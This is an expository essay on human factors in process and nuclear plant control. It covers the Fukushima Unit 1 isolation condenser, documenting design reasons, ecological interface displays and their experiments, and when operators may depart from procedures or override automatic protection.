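Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had an isolation condenser, a cooling device that the plant's other reactors lacked. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of cold water, condensed, and ran back by gravity, so the device worked without a pump as long as its valves were open. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the reactor shut down and the condenser started automatically. The operators switched it on and off by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. Less than an hour after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment.

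The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the valves closed almost completely when the plant lost both the alternating current that ran large equipment and the direct current that ran the controls, and that the condenser did not work after that. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Government Investigation Committee Releases Interim Report* describes the same finding by the government's investigators, who ruled out a rupture as the explanation.

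The valves closed by design. The condenser's pipes carry reactor steam out of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a broken pipe would release radioactive steam. A detection circuit monitored the pipes and signaled the valves to close if one broke. It also signaled them to close if it lost its own power, because it could then no longer detect a break. This is a sound choice for containing radioactivity, but the flood that cut off the circuit's power also disabled the reactor's other cooling, so the valves shut off the condenser when it was most needed.

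The staff did not recognise this at first. The panel lights were out, and none of the operators on shift had used the condenser in actual operation before that day. When some battery power returned in the early evening, the lamps showed that the valves were closed. The operators opened them, saw steam for a short while, and closed one again because they feared that the tank was running out of water. Staff in the site's emergency centre, in another building, continued to believe for hours that the condenser was working. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) of the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations puts misjudgement of the condenser first among the problems in the plant's own response. According to the committee's chapter *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, the plant's rules made the shift supervisors responsible for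 decisions about controlling the reactors in an accident. The people who most needed to understand the valves were therefore in the dark control room.

The accident supports part of the claim that operators need to know the reasons for a design. The staff did not know that the valves close when the control power fails. Strictly speaking, that is a cause rather than a reason, and a careful reader could find it in the circuit diagrams. But knowing the reason makes the cause much easier to remember and apply. An operator who knows that the circuit treats a loss of power as a possible pipe break will expect closed valves in a blackout. One who has only read the diagrams must work in the dark after an earthquake and recall one line among thousands.

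Knowing this might still not have saved the reactor. Some of the valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them, and their motors had no power. An operator who realised at once that the condenser had stopped could have reported it and pressed for another source of water several hours earlier, though that may not have been early enough. The Science Council of Japan did count the condenser among the issues that were key to preventing a severe accident. The designers had a gap in their knowledge too, because they had given the operators no dependable way to see the valves' positions without electricity. Even specialists found it hard to work out what the condenser had done, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) still had a section on it three and a half years later.

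### Wrong, too long, or secret

Fukushima suggests an objection to teaching operators the designers' reasoning, which is that designers are often wrong. *Improving design processes in the nuclear domain* (Macchi, Gotcheva and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that design errors contributed to 55 per cent of accidents in the chemical industry and 46 per cent in the nuclear industry. In the paper's 14 interviews with people from Nordic power companies, design firms and the regulators, there were complaints about designers who have a picture of the plant in their heads and see no need to visit it. One person gave the example of a door that might turn out to open the wrong way.

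Operators need to know the reasons for design decisions because they can check a stated reason against the plant. If the record for the feed interlock reads "assumes the product valve is shut", an operator who sees that the valve is open knows the reason does not apply. Without a record, the operator can only obey the interlock or override it. A wrong reason can still do harm, since people tend to trust what comes from the designer, so each reason should be recorded with its assumptions and some indication of how sure the designer was. Macchi and colleagues doubted that designers would volunteer this. A decision may involve more uncertainty than a designer wants to reveal, especially to a customer paying for a safe plant.

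The amount of information is a more practical problem. A plant with 2,000 interlocks and a page of reasons for each has a 2,000-page book that nobody will open while a vessel is overheating. Wahlstrom and colleagues thought ordinary plant documents impractical for control room work and wanted to give operators access to the designer's computer files. In a disturbance an operator could look up the purpose of one interlock, and on quiet shifts the same files would serve for training. The training may be the more valuable use, because an operator with four minutes to act will mostly rely on what he or she already knows. The five levels also limit the search. An operator who needs cooling can start from that function and ignore everything that has nothing to do with it. (Later researchers built displays on this principle.)

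Suppliers also have motives for keeping quiet. A competitor could profit from knowing the reasoning behind a design, and an injured party's lawyer could use a written admission of doubt. Contracts can make this worse. Macchi and colleagues found that power companies sometimes sign with a design firm without explaining all the complications of nuclear work, and that design firms are reluctant to accept new requirements after signing. One interviewee valued having the designers and operating staff in the same company because they then don't have to fight over money. A company that buys its plant from an outside supplier can require in the contract that the supplier explain the reasons for its design, but it has to do so before signing, when it knows least about what it will want to ask.

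### Writing the reasons down

Companies now record more of the reasons behind their designs than they did when Rasmussen and Goodstein wrote. Since 1992, American rules have required companies with highly hazardous chemicals at their plants to record in writing the safe limits for temperature, pressure and flow, and the consequences of exceeding them. Under IEC 62682, the international standard for alarm systems, companies should document what each alarm is for, what the operator should do about it, and what happens if nobody responds. Under IEC 61511, they should specify each automatic safety function, including the safe state and the requirements for any bypass. American nuclear companies spent years, mainly in the late 1980s and the 1990s, reconstructing the design basis of their plants from old calculations and suppliers' files.

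A record of this kind would answer many of the operator's questions about the feed interlock. It would probably contain the limit and the danger, but it is less likely to contain the alternatives the designer rejected, the assumptions behind the number, or the other safeguards that depend on it. Practice also falls short of the standards, and after hurried commissioning of the kind Ayres and colleagues described, the record may already have gaps at handover.

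Documenting a design is difficult partly because of timing. Wahlstrom and colleagues noted that a designer who documents a solution too early has to rewrite the document after every change, while one who waits until the end is likely to leave things out. They proposed making the record a by-product of design. Each goal and requirement would get a code, the designer would attach the right code to each technical solution, and a computer could later trace any device back to its purpose. They built a demonstration system that worked this way. The method makes it easy to record that an interlock serves a particular requirement, but it does not record why the designer chose an interlock rather than a larger vessel.

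Three decades later, Macchi and colleagues still described documentation as a task that takes designers' time and may strike them as unnecessary and disturbing. One engineer they interviewed found the records of past projects helpful, but would "simply find some folders there" and see what others had done.

Designers can record the reasons for their interlocks fairly quickly if they write while they still remember them. At twenty minutes each, 500 interlocks would take about 170 hours. Keeping the reasons correct takes more work, because every modification can invalidate a reason elsewhere in the plant. If engineers later change the feed to a more reactive liquid and nobody updates the recorded reason, the operator at the hot vessel will read that the interlock only prevents overfilling, open the product valve, and start the pump.

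## Displays built on the designers' model of the plant

Written reasons for a design help only if someone keeps them correct and the operator finds the right page in time. The physical laws behind a design are easier to keep current because engineers cannot change them, and a computer can apply them continuously to live readings. In 1987 Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed that designers put their models of the plant into the control room computer so that operators could see how the plant departed from normal.

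### Checking readings against the balances

To build a typical computer aid at the time, a designer imagined a set of faults, worked out the symptoms of each, and programmed the computer to recognise those symptoms and give the operator prepared advice. Rasmussen and Goodstein expected operators to stop trusting such aids, because the aids would give trivial answers in common situations and wrong answers in rare ones. They instead wanted the computer to analyse the plant's actual readings with the engineers' own tools, such as steam tables, pump charts, and mass and energy balances.

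The computer would first check whether the sensors agree. It would then combine the readings into flows and the flows into balances, moving up the levels of the abstraction hierarchy. At each level, it would compare the results with normal values for the current type of operation, taken from data on routine running. The screen would show any departures from normal, for example that more heat is entering the vessel than leaving it. It would not recommend an action, because the operator may have information that the computer probably doesn't, such as last night's repair or the company's urgent need for this batch.

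The earlier mismatch at the heated vessel shows the limits of such a display. With the liquid at a steady 90 °C, the meters show 2,000 kg an hour flowing in and 1,600 flowing out, but the float does not move. The mass balance shows that 400 kg an hour are unaccounted for, but not whether the cause is a leak or a faulty instrument.

The energy balance rules out one possibility. Warming a kilogram of feed from 15 °C to 90 °C takes 300 kilojoules, so an inflow of 2,000 kg an hour needs 600 megajoules an hour, while an inflow of 1,600 kg an hour needs only 480. These figures ignore heat losses and any heat from a reaction. A second level sensor and the contents of the tank downstream distinguish between the other cases.

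| What is wrong | Heat supplied, megajoules an hour | Second level sensor | Gain in the next tank, kg an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel leaks | 600 | steady | 1,600 |
| The inflow meter reads too high | 480 | steady | 1,600 |
| The outflow meter reads too low | 600 | steady | 2,000 |
| The float is stuck | 600 | rising | 1,600 |

Each row is different, so the operator can identify the fault from the readings without a list of the ways a vessel can leak. This works only if there is a single fault. If the inflow meter reads 400 kg an hour too high and the heat meter reads a quarter too high, the readings match the first row exactly, and the operator will look for a leak that does not exist.

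Rasmussen and Goodstein also wanted the computer to help operators with the next step, choosing what to do. It would list the equipment that could perform a lost function and mark what was out for maintenance. If the cooling coil was blocked, the list might include the feed pump, but only if somebody had entered the pump as a possible source of cold liquid.

Nordic researchers had already tried part of this on a simplified simulation of a pressurised-water reactor. Goodstein (1985) reported in *Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems* that participants had to identify the state of the plant from displays of its mass and energy flows instead of the usual equipment diagrams. With suitable training and practice, they learned to look for and use this information. This was only a first requirement, and later experiments had to test whether people diagnose faults better with such displays.

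### Ecological interface design

Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente developed the idea into a general method, ecological interface design, which they first proposed in 1989. They borrowed the word "ecological" from a school of psychology that studies perception through the relation between an organism and its surroundings. They believed training and good layout cannot remove human error, because many errors come from the same adaptation that makes people skilled. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, they therefore recommended displays that make errors less likely and help people recover from them.

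Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, mocked the conventional control room, which has a separate meter for each measurement, by imagining someone tying a shoe with the same kind of display. The person types commands to two robot arms and watches 15 meters, which show the three coordinates of each arm, each lace and the shoe. The meters show nearly all the information needed, but the task becomes absurdly hard, and the person might not even notice when a lace breaks.

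The stated aim of ecological interface design is to support operators in events that neither they nor the designer anticipated. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) pointed out that designers usually choose what to display by selecting a set of events and working out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one. This procedure cannot provide for events outside the set.

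These displays are based on a model of the plant in working order. When the plant is working, its variables obey certain constraints. For example, the flows balance, a pump delivers a known flow at a given pressure, and the temperature stays within its limits. A fault breaks one or more of these constraints. An operator can see this only if the display includes every variable in the broken constraint. Since nobody knows beforehand which constraint will break, the display has to include the variables for all of them.

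Vicente and Rasmussen derived three design principles, one for each level of behaviour. To support practised skill, operators should act on the display itself, for example by dragging a valve's pointer to a new setting instead of typing a command. To support rule-based behaviour, each cue on the screen should always correspond to the same single constraint of the plant. To support reasoning, the display should show the plant at every level of the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators do not have to hold the whole model in mind.

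The second principle, which is the most original, is to give operators better signs, because people prefer acting on familiar signs to reasoning. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level reliably indicated how much water the system held only while the water was not boiling. A display that plotted the system's temperature and pressure against the boiling point would have shown the crew that the water was boiling. They could then have used a simple rule about the plot to reach the conclusion a physicist would have reached by calculation.

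### The DURESS display

Most laboratory work on the method has used DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation). Two pumped streams of water can each feed either of two reservoirs. The operator operates six valves, two pumps and a heater for each reservoir, and must keep the reservoirs at 40 °C and 20 °C while meeting a changing demand for water from each. The controls act with a delay. An operator can let a reservoir overflow, or damage it by heating it when it is empty.

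The ecological display shows the mass balance of each reservoir as a sort of funnel. A bar at the top represents the inflow, a bar at the bottom represents the outflow, and a line joins their ends. The line slants one way if the top bar is longer and the volume should be rising, and the other way if the bottom bar is longer and the volume should be falling. In the worked balance above, the line would slant towards a rising level while the level mark beside it stayed still, so an operator could see the contradiction without doing any subtraction.

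A second graphic relates temperature to the two balances. The temperature of the water depends on its energy divided by its volume, and the display draws this relation as a diagonal line whose slope changes with the volume. If a reservoir's temperature drifts and the slope has changed, the operator should look at the water flows. If the slope hasn't changed, the trouble is in the energy balance, and the bars show whether the heater, the incoming water or the outflow is responsible. A blocked valve is even easier to diagnose, because its setting shows it open while the flow through it is zero.

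The graphic also shows why an operator should settle the volume before the temperature. Adding water changes both, but heating changes only the temperature. Vicente and Rasmussen cited a 1986 experiment on a similar plant in which most participants discovered this order after 12 trials, and expected people to find it sooner when they could see the diagonal move.

### Experiments with students and professional operators

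The first test, which Vicente and Rasmussen described in 1992, compared this display with a plainer one that showed only the equipment settings and the variables the operator had to control. Novices and people who knew the theory of such processes watched DURESS for 25 to 30 seconds at a time. In some trials the plant worked normally, in some it had a fault, and in some its behaviour broke the laws of physics. After each trial the participants recalled the final readings and diagnosed the state of the plant. They had one session to get used to each display, received no training in diagnosis, and never learned whether they had been right.

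The ecological display led to better diagnoses, mainly among the people who knew the theory. Participants who remembered the flows and balances well also tended to diagnose well, but memory for equipment settings made no significant difference. Participants remembered the physically impossible trials worse than the others, although the display looked the same, which suggests that they had been using the physical relations and not just the picture.

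The two displays differed in content as well as form, since only the ecological one showed the flow through each valve. An ordinary flow meter beside each valve would have made a blockage just as easy to find. The experiment therefore supports showing operators the functional information, but it is much weaker evidence for presenting that information as funnels and diagonals.

It also left open how ordinary users perform after months of practice. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1997), in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, compared an ecological display with a conventional piping diagram over six months, using DURESS II, an interactive version of the simulation. Participants started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end the groups exchanged displays. The group with the ecological display generally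 detected faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and recovered from them faster.

But the experiment had only six participants, three in each group. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if all three users of one display had beaten all three users of the other, chance alone would produce that result once in 20 such studies. Individuals also differed a good deal. Someone can learn to manipulate a funnel by its shape and know little about the water. From the same experiment, the researchers concluded that the display improved people's understanding of the plant only if they thought about what it showed them.

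In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) tested the method with professional operators on an industrial simulator of a petrochemical process. The operators monitored the process, diagnosed several kinds of events and responded to them. Jamieson compared conventional displays with two ecological ones, one derived only from an analysis of the plant and one that also included information about the operators' tasks. Operators with an ecological display completed the trials more quickly, in line with much of the laboratory work. They did so even though professionals have years of practice with conventional displays, which should have favoured the old design.

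*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns and colleagues, 2008) is the most direct test of the method's main claim. Six crews of licensed operators in a nuclear simulator used three kinds of display: the traditional one, an improved one designed around the users' tasks, and an ecological one. The scenarios included both anticipated events with a procedure to follow and events for which the crews had no procedure. The researchers measured situation awareness, meaning how well the operators knew what was happening in the plant and what would happen next.

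The ecological displays improved awareness in the scenarios without a procedure, mainly while the crews were still detecting the problem. They brought no consistent benefit elsewhere, and the crews sometimes did worse with them on individual measures. One would expect this pattern if the displays work as Vicente and Rasmussen intended, and a general liking for new graphics would not explain it. However, the benefit appeared in one part of a complicated comparison among six crews, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Better awareness also doesn't guarantee the right response, since an operator may see at once that the vessel has lost its cooling and still choose the wrong remedy.

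### Staging an unanticipated event

In these experiments, as in other simulator trials, researchers had to plan the "unanticipated" events. Such an event can still be a fair test if it is new to the participants and absent from the designer's list of faults. The ecological display was not built around such a list, so a programmed leak can be a fair test of it.

The test is less fair if the same people build the display and choose the faults. They know which faults the funnel shows well and may unintentionally choose ones that upset a mass balance. A stricter experiment would have a separate team choose the faults after the display was finished. The number of faults matters as well as the number of participants. By the arithmetic used earlier for crews in simulated emergencies, a display that helps with all six randomly chosen faults could still fail to help with up to 39 per cent of the faults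 from which they were drawn.

Unlike a real plant, DURESS also has a display built on the same equations that simulate its water, so the display's model of a healthy plant is exactly right. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that nobody has an exact model of a real system. Pipes roughen, sensors drift and heat escapes through the insulation, so even a healthy plant never quite matches its equations.

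Participants also know that they are in an experiment, so they expect faults and have little to lose from a mistake. These conditions make it risky to assume that a difference between two displays would be as large on a night shift in a real control room. They do not explain why one display did better, because they apply to both.

### Sensors and the designer's own mistakes

An ecological display needs more measurements than a conventional one, and its balances are only as accurate as the instruments. Suppose each flow meter on the heated vessel is accurate to 2 per cent. Errors of 40 and 32 kg an hour then combine to about 51, so a discrepancy of 400 stands out, but a leak of 30 can't be distinguished from measurement error. If a plant has few sensors, the computer has to calculate the missing values from the others, and one bad reading can then distort several parts of the display. Reising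 and Sanderson tested this with a simulated pasteurising plant, and their finding is the title of their 2004 paper, *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface*.

People tend to forget what a display leaves out, so its gaps are more serious than they appear. Vicente and Rasmussen described an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who showed people a diagram of possible faults with some branches missing. Both novices and technical experts largely ignored the missing faults. In another study, people who received a deliberately incomplete diagram of a decision did worse than people who had no diagram. A polished display of the whole plant may therefore mislead an operator more than a wall of separate meters, which nobody mistakes for a complete account.

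Vicente and Rasmussen saw this danger and wrote that the operator has "to trust the designer". In the shoe example, the designer did not think of measuring the tension in the lace, which would have revealed the break. Vicente and Rasmussen answered that the laws of physics still hold in a damaged plant. If heat comes from a source that nobody modelled, the energy balance will be wrong by that amount, and the operator will at least know that something is adding heat. A designer can also mark which values are measured by sensors and which are calculated, so that the operator knows what to doubt.

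Displays built on the designers' model help with faults in the plant, but not with faults in the designers' understanding of it. Vicente and Rasmussen accepted that designers can display only the constraints they know about. If the designers do not know that the feed becomes reactive above 95 °C, no level of the display will show it, and the operator will find out when the energy balance no longer holds. "Unanticipated" events, as Vicente and Rasmussen use the term, are therefore unexpected breaks in relations that the designers understood.

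### Why most control rooms look different

Companies have been slow to install these displays. Paulsen (2005), in *Design of Process Displays based on Risk Analysis Techniques*, described a study of four plants with recently installed screens. The screens mainly showed diagrams of pipes and equipment with measurements beside them as numbers. At three plants an operator had designed the screens, mostly from experience, and at the fourth an electrical department employee had copied the piping drawings. Paulsen found almost no design strategy at any of the plants. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* describes a similar situation at three refineries the researchers visited. None of the systems helped with decisions, and operators had to combine the data themselves.

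Ecological interface design takes a lot of work, because a company has to identify the constraints of the whole plant at every level and then devise a graphic for each. DURESS has ten things to adjust, while a refinery has thousands. Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*, used several methods of analysis to design an interface for one petrochemical process. Upton, Doherty and O'Regan (2007), in *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, complained that the principles for the visual part are quite abstract and sometimes difficult to apply. Vicente and Rasmussen had kept them abstract on purpose because each plant needs its own solution, but this doesn't make them easier to apply when time is short.

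A company can spread the cost by starting small. One well-designed funnel display can be reused for every tank that has the necessary sensors, and an overview of the main balances would be useful even if the other screens stayed the same. In nuclear power, Leo Beltracchi designed an overview display based on a power station's steam cycle, and Vicente and Rasmussen reported that a plant had installed it and that its operators liked it. The operators' approval is weak evidence of safety, but it does counter the concern that such displays are too theoretical for a working control room.

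Displays based on the designers' model help mostly in rare events, so slow adoption doesn't show that they fail. A manager who compares two control rooms over an ordinary year will see the cost of the analysis but little of the benefit. Similarly, operators who design screens from experience know best what they look at every day, but their screens may lack a comparison they would need when something unusual happens, such as a float sticking.

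A stronger reason for caution is that most disturbances are anticipated, and people handle those with procedures. An operator who has recognised a familiar fault needs to know the next step, the valve number and the limit to watch, and a display of the energy balance shows none of these. The ecological displays gave crews in the nuclear simulator no consistent benefit when they had a procedure, and Burns and colleagues wanted further work on combining such displays with procedures. Jamieson tried something similar by including information about tasks in the second display. Vicente and Rasmussen themselves thought that displays designed around tasks would probably be more useful where the work is highly predictable.

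Rasmussen and Goodstein had suggested connecting procedures to such a display by filing instructions under the function to be restored instead of the event that had disturbed it. An operator who saw that the vessel was gaining more heat than it lost could then go straight to the instructions for cooling it, whether the cause was a blocked coil, a closed valve or something nobody had anticipated.

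## Procedures, automatic protection and the authority to depart from them

An operator who has found the instructions for cooling the vessel must still decide how closely to follow them. The automatic protection may already have acted, following a decision the designer made years earlier. Whether the automatic system, the written instructions or the people on shift take precedence depends on how the designer divided the decisions among them.

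### Two ways to divide the decisions

Rasmussen and Goodstein described two common arrangements. In one, the designer and the operator have separate goals. The designer protects the plant with automatic equipment, and the operator keeps it producing within the limits that the equipment enforces. At the heated vessel, the operator tries to hold the liquid at 90 °C, and the shutdown acts at 98 °C whatever the operator is doing. Designers choose this arrangement when people would react too slowly or when a mistake would be too serious. The arrangement seems to need almost no communication, because each side makes its own decisions and responsibilities are clear.

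Designers are rarely confident enough in automatic protection to rely on it alone. They usually want operators to check that it has worked and to step in if it hasn't, so the operator and the automatic system both work on the same decision. Suppose the temperature climbs from 98 to 99 °C in the first minute after a shutdown. The protection may be working normally while steam left in the coil gives up its heat, or the cooling valve may have stuck. To tell which, the operator needs to know what the designer expected the shutdown to do, how quickly, and why.

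In the other arrangement, the designer and the operator share a task. The operator works out what has happened, because symptoms vary too much for the designer to list them all. The designer supplies written instructions for responding to each type of event. An error by either one makes the response unsuitable. If operators identify the type of event correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the written response suits 90 per cent of events of that type, about one event in seven gets an unsuitable response.

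Operators can improve on that figure only by comparing the instructions with the actual state of the plant. To do this, they need to know what the designer assumed, for example that the feed pump would be available. Rasmussen and Goodstein concluded that instructions should be recommended practice for operators to adapt, and that a company that treats them as strict orders will get unreliable results.

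Five years later, an expert group took a similar view in the IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992). It wanted designers to automate rigid, tedious and stressful tasks, and to make automatic systems so reliable that nobody has to take over when one fails. Any failure should be gradual, so that operators don't suddenly have to control something they have seldom practised controlling. The group still expected operators to have a role for the foreseeable future, as "situation managers" who deal with the unexpected, because nobody can fully analyse a plant in advance. These recommendations are compatible only for failures the designer foresaw, because the operator has to take over when the automation itself fails in an unexpected way.

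### From information to order

The designer's messages to the operator, on paper or on a screen, range from neutral information through advice, recommendation and instruction to a direct order. Rasmussen and Goodstein pointed out that the form of a message, apart from its content, implicitly allocates authority and responsibility. They did not define each form, but the example of the heated vessel suggests how the forms differ.

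| Form | Message about the hot vessel | Who decides | Who answers for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | More heat is entering than leaving | The operator | The designer for the accuracy of the figures, the operator for the action |
| Advice | Cold feed might cool the vessel | The operator, who is free to ignore it | Mainly the operator |
| Recommendation | Draining is the best option | The operator, who needs a reason to refuse | Both |
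| Instruction | If the cooling coil is blocked, drain the vessel | The designer, provided the operator finds that the coil is blocked | The designer for the plan, the operator for applying it to the right case |
| Order | Drain the vessel now | The designer or the company | Whoever gave the order |

Problems arise when the form of a message conflicts with company policy. Suppose a screen shows "DRAIN VESSEL" in red capitals while the manual describes the computer as an adviser. An operator who obeys and loses a good batch is blamed for not using judgement, and one who refuses and loses the vessel is blamed for ignoring a warning, even though neither clearly had the authority to choose. A company can avoid this by deciding beforehand which messages are orders and wording only those as orders.

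According to Rasmussen and Goodstein, neutral information causes the least friction because it describes the plant without telling the operator what to do. It also leaves the operator with the most work. During a fast disturbance, a clear instruction that fits the situation may be more useful than an accurate account of the energy balance.

### Whether operators accept a computer's advice

Advice does no good if operators ignore it. Rasmussen and Goodstein cited 1970 research in the US Navy, which found that people were less willing to accept new equipment when those who introduced it had neglected the conditions of use, misjudged the demands of the job, or left users feeling unable to handle it. They also borrowed a list of what people need to cooperate, including being able to predict each other's goals, knowing who is accountable if something goes wrong, and continuing to learn how the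 other behaves.

A computer is an awkward partner by these standards. Operators change with every shift, and the company's goals and rules change over the years, so what the operator and the computer have learned about each other may no longer hold. Rasmussen and Goodstein considered it critical that the computer be able to explain its conclusions. They also noticed that designers had worried about how operators would take criticism from a computer but had hardly considered how operators might criticize the computer. For example, an operator who knows that a technician replaced a sensor last night should have a way to correct the computer.

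Rasmussen and Goodstein did not test these proposals on operators. Designers should also not aim for acceptance alone, since operators should accept good advice and reject bad advice. Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 disturbances, of which 95 are familiar and five are rare. It is right about all the familiar ones and two of the rare ones, or 97 per cent overall. But the operators already knew what to do in the familiar cases, and the aid was wrong in three of the five cases where they needed help. Operators who judge the aid by its overall record will trust it too much in the next rare event, and those who have seldom found it useful will have stopped reading it.

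### Procedures for events and procedures for functions

Emergency procedures at a nuclear plant are the most developed form of stored advice, and they come in two kinds. An event-based procedure starts from a diagnosis. For example, a crew that has identified a loss of coolant, in which water escapes from the reactor system, opens the procedure for that accident. Its steps are designed for such a leak and are meant to cool the reactor and lower its pressure. If the crew has misdiagnosed the event, the steps may not help.

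A symptom-based procedure starts from the readings, so the crew can use it to protect a function such as heat removal without knowing what went wrong. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, and the steam generators remove this heat as long as pumps supply them with water. If that supply fails, the crew opens the procedure for loss of heat sink, whether the cause is a broken pump, a closed valve or something nobody anticipated. The crew then tries to restore the supply by several routes. At one American plant, if the water level in three steam generators drops below 24 per cent, the crew stops trying and turns to "bleed and feed", which means letting hot coolant out through relief valves and pumping cold water in.

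After Three Mile Island, where the crew had searched for a procedure that did not exist, the American regulator had companies rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms and safety functions. Such procedures are now standard in nuclear plants. Rasmussen and Goodstein criticized stored diagnosis as trivial in common events and wrong in rare ones, and they extended this criticism to symptom-based procedures. In their view, the designer had merely done the diagnosis in advance and written it up as a series of questions for the operator to follow, like a naturalist's field guide.

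That objection applies to only some "symptom-based" procedures. It applies to a series of questions that leads the crew to a named event, because the questions are a stored diagnosis and can lead to the wrong name. It does not apply to a procedure that restores a vital function, such as the heat sink, without diagnosing the event. Modern nuclear procedures combine the two types, and the crew switches from an event procedure to a function procedure when a vital function is in danger. However, the function procedure may not start until the function has already deteriorated, and it does not find the leak.

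### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored a study of whether crews can manage by following such procedures step by step. For *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) filmed crews of four or five people in the training simulators of two plants. Some crews were on regular shifts, and others were office staff who kept up their licences. Up to 11 crews at each plant handled two emergencies, and the researchers analysed 38 cases. They looked for anything a crew did or said that the current step had not called for.

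The first emergency was a leak from the high-pressure reactor system into a low-pressure cooling system outside the containment. The early symptoms resembled an ordinary leak inside the containment, because a relief valve on the low-pressure system discharged into a tank there, which then burst. At the first plant, the procedure eventually required the crew to identify and isolate the leak, but did not explain how. Eight of 11 crews found a single plausible explanation for all the symptoms. Two thought there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea that something was wrong with the cooling system. Three crews started with an implausible theory and later replaced it with a better one, suggested each time by a different crew member.

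The second plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews had no authorised way to reach it. The loss-of-coolant procedure sent crews to it if they found radiation in a neighbouring building. Six crews reached that check before the radiation appeared, and the rules for using the procedures gave them no reason to repeat it. Two others had already moved to a different procedure. Three of the eight opened the right procedure anyway, on their own judgement. Five of the nine crews had suspected early on that this was not an ordinary leak, because they saw fewer symptoms in the containment than they expected.

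The other emergency was a loss of heat sink with an extra fault. The procedure required the crew to open and close a relief valve on the pressuriser. The valve then leaked although its indicator showed it closed, much like the fault at Three Mile Island. At the first plant, the procedure also required crews to block the automatic start of safety injection, the system that pumps emergency cooling water into the reactor. It included a caution that they might have to start the system by hand "if conditions degrade".

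Conditions did degrade, as a steam bubble formed in the reactor vessel and the water level there fell. But six of the eight crews said afterwards that they had believed they could not act until a reading met an explicit criterion. One supervisor searched the procedure and concluded that "there is nothing that jumps me beyond this step". There was a case for waiting, because safety injection would have made it harder to restore the steam generators' water. Few crews, however, weighed that danger against the one in the reactor vessel, and most looked for a rule.

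At the second plant, crews recovered the water supply by an unusual route and then returned to their earlier procedure. Following one of its steps would have closed the valves they had just opened and cut off the water again. All eight crews that reached this step skipped it. A later step called for safety injection if the pressure in the reactor system was low. All seven crews that reached that step decided against injection because they attributed the low pressure to the rapid cooling they had caused. Five crews were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was still leaking and safety injection would have been the correct response.

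Roth and colleagues concluded that crews need to form their own understanding of the plant even when they have detailed procedures. The best reply, which Roth and colleagues also set out, is that the procedures are meant only to prevent damage to the core, not to be the ideal response to every fault. Crews that followed them by rote would eventually have prevented serious damage in all these scenarios. Roth and colleagues granted this but noted that conditions would have become much worse first. In one scenario, the water level in the reactor vessel would have dropped below 40 per cent before the procedure dealt with the problem.

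Another reply is to write better procedures. This closes some gaps, and a later edition of the guidelines behind the first plant's procedures directed crews to instructions for the leak. Gaps that depend on timing are harder to close. If a procedure has ten questions, and the symptom for each may appear before or after the crew reaches that question, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns. A computer that kept checking for radiation after the crew had moved on would solve the problem in the leak scenario, but it would only catch symptoms it was programmed to monitor.

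The researchers chose scenarios in which the procedures would fall short, so the results do not show how often this happens in real emergencies. They also had to infer the crews' reasoning from what people said aloud. In one of the two crews that wrongly declined safety injection, three of the four members knew the scenario and were playing along, so that case tested only one person. The study is still good evidence that a licensed crew can follow an approved procedure correctly and miss instructions it needs as a result.

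Another simulator study, published by the NRC, tested eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland, four in a conventional plant setting and four in an advanced one. Crew size, plant type and the combination of the two all affected performance. Crew size matters for departures from procedure because one person has to keep working through the steps while another checks whether they still make sense. Roth and colleagues found that doing both was one of the hardest parts of the leak scenarios.

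### Overriding automatic protection

Cancelling an automatic safety action is more dangerous than skipping a written step, because the action may be the only thing preventing an accident. The crew at Three Mile Island throttled emergency cooling that had started correctly, and the operator at the glycerol plant raised the setting of a trip meant to prevent an explosion. Rasmussen and Goodstein called mistaken overruling of automatic safety actions one of the major prediction problems in safety assessment. Analysts cannot estimate how often an operator will be sincerely convinced that the protection is wrong in the way they can estimate how often a valve sticks.

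If a company forbids overrides altogether, operators lose their last remedy when automatic protection acts wrongly. At Fukushima, the condenser's valves closed automatically because a circuit had lost power, and the operators were right to try to reopen them.

Some of this disagreement disappears if one distinguishes adding to the automatic protection from cancelling it. Hardly anyone objects to an operator shutting a plant down by hand because the automatic shutdown has failed. If the automatic system stops a plant unnecessarily and the plant is safe when stopped, the company loses only production, so a ban on cancelling the shutdown does not make the plant less safe. The hard cases are those where the protective action itself creates a danger, or where an interlock blocks the only available remedy, as with the feed pump at the hot vessel.

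Suppose an operator is tempted to cancel an automatic action on 100 occasions, and the automatic system is right on 95 of them and wrong on five. Suppose also that the operator judges correctly nine times in ten.

| Rule | Mistaken overrides | Wrong automatic actions left in place | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One operator decides | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Two people must agree | about 1 | about 1 | about 2 |

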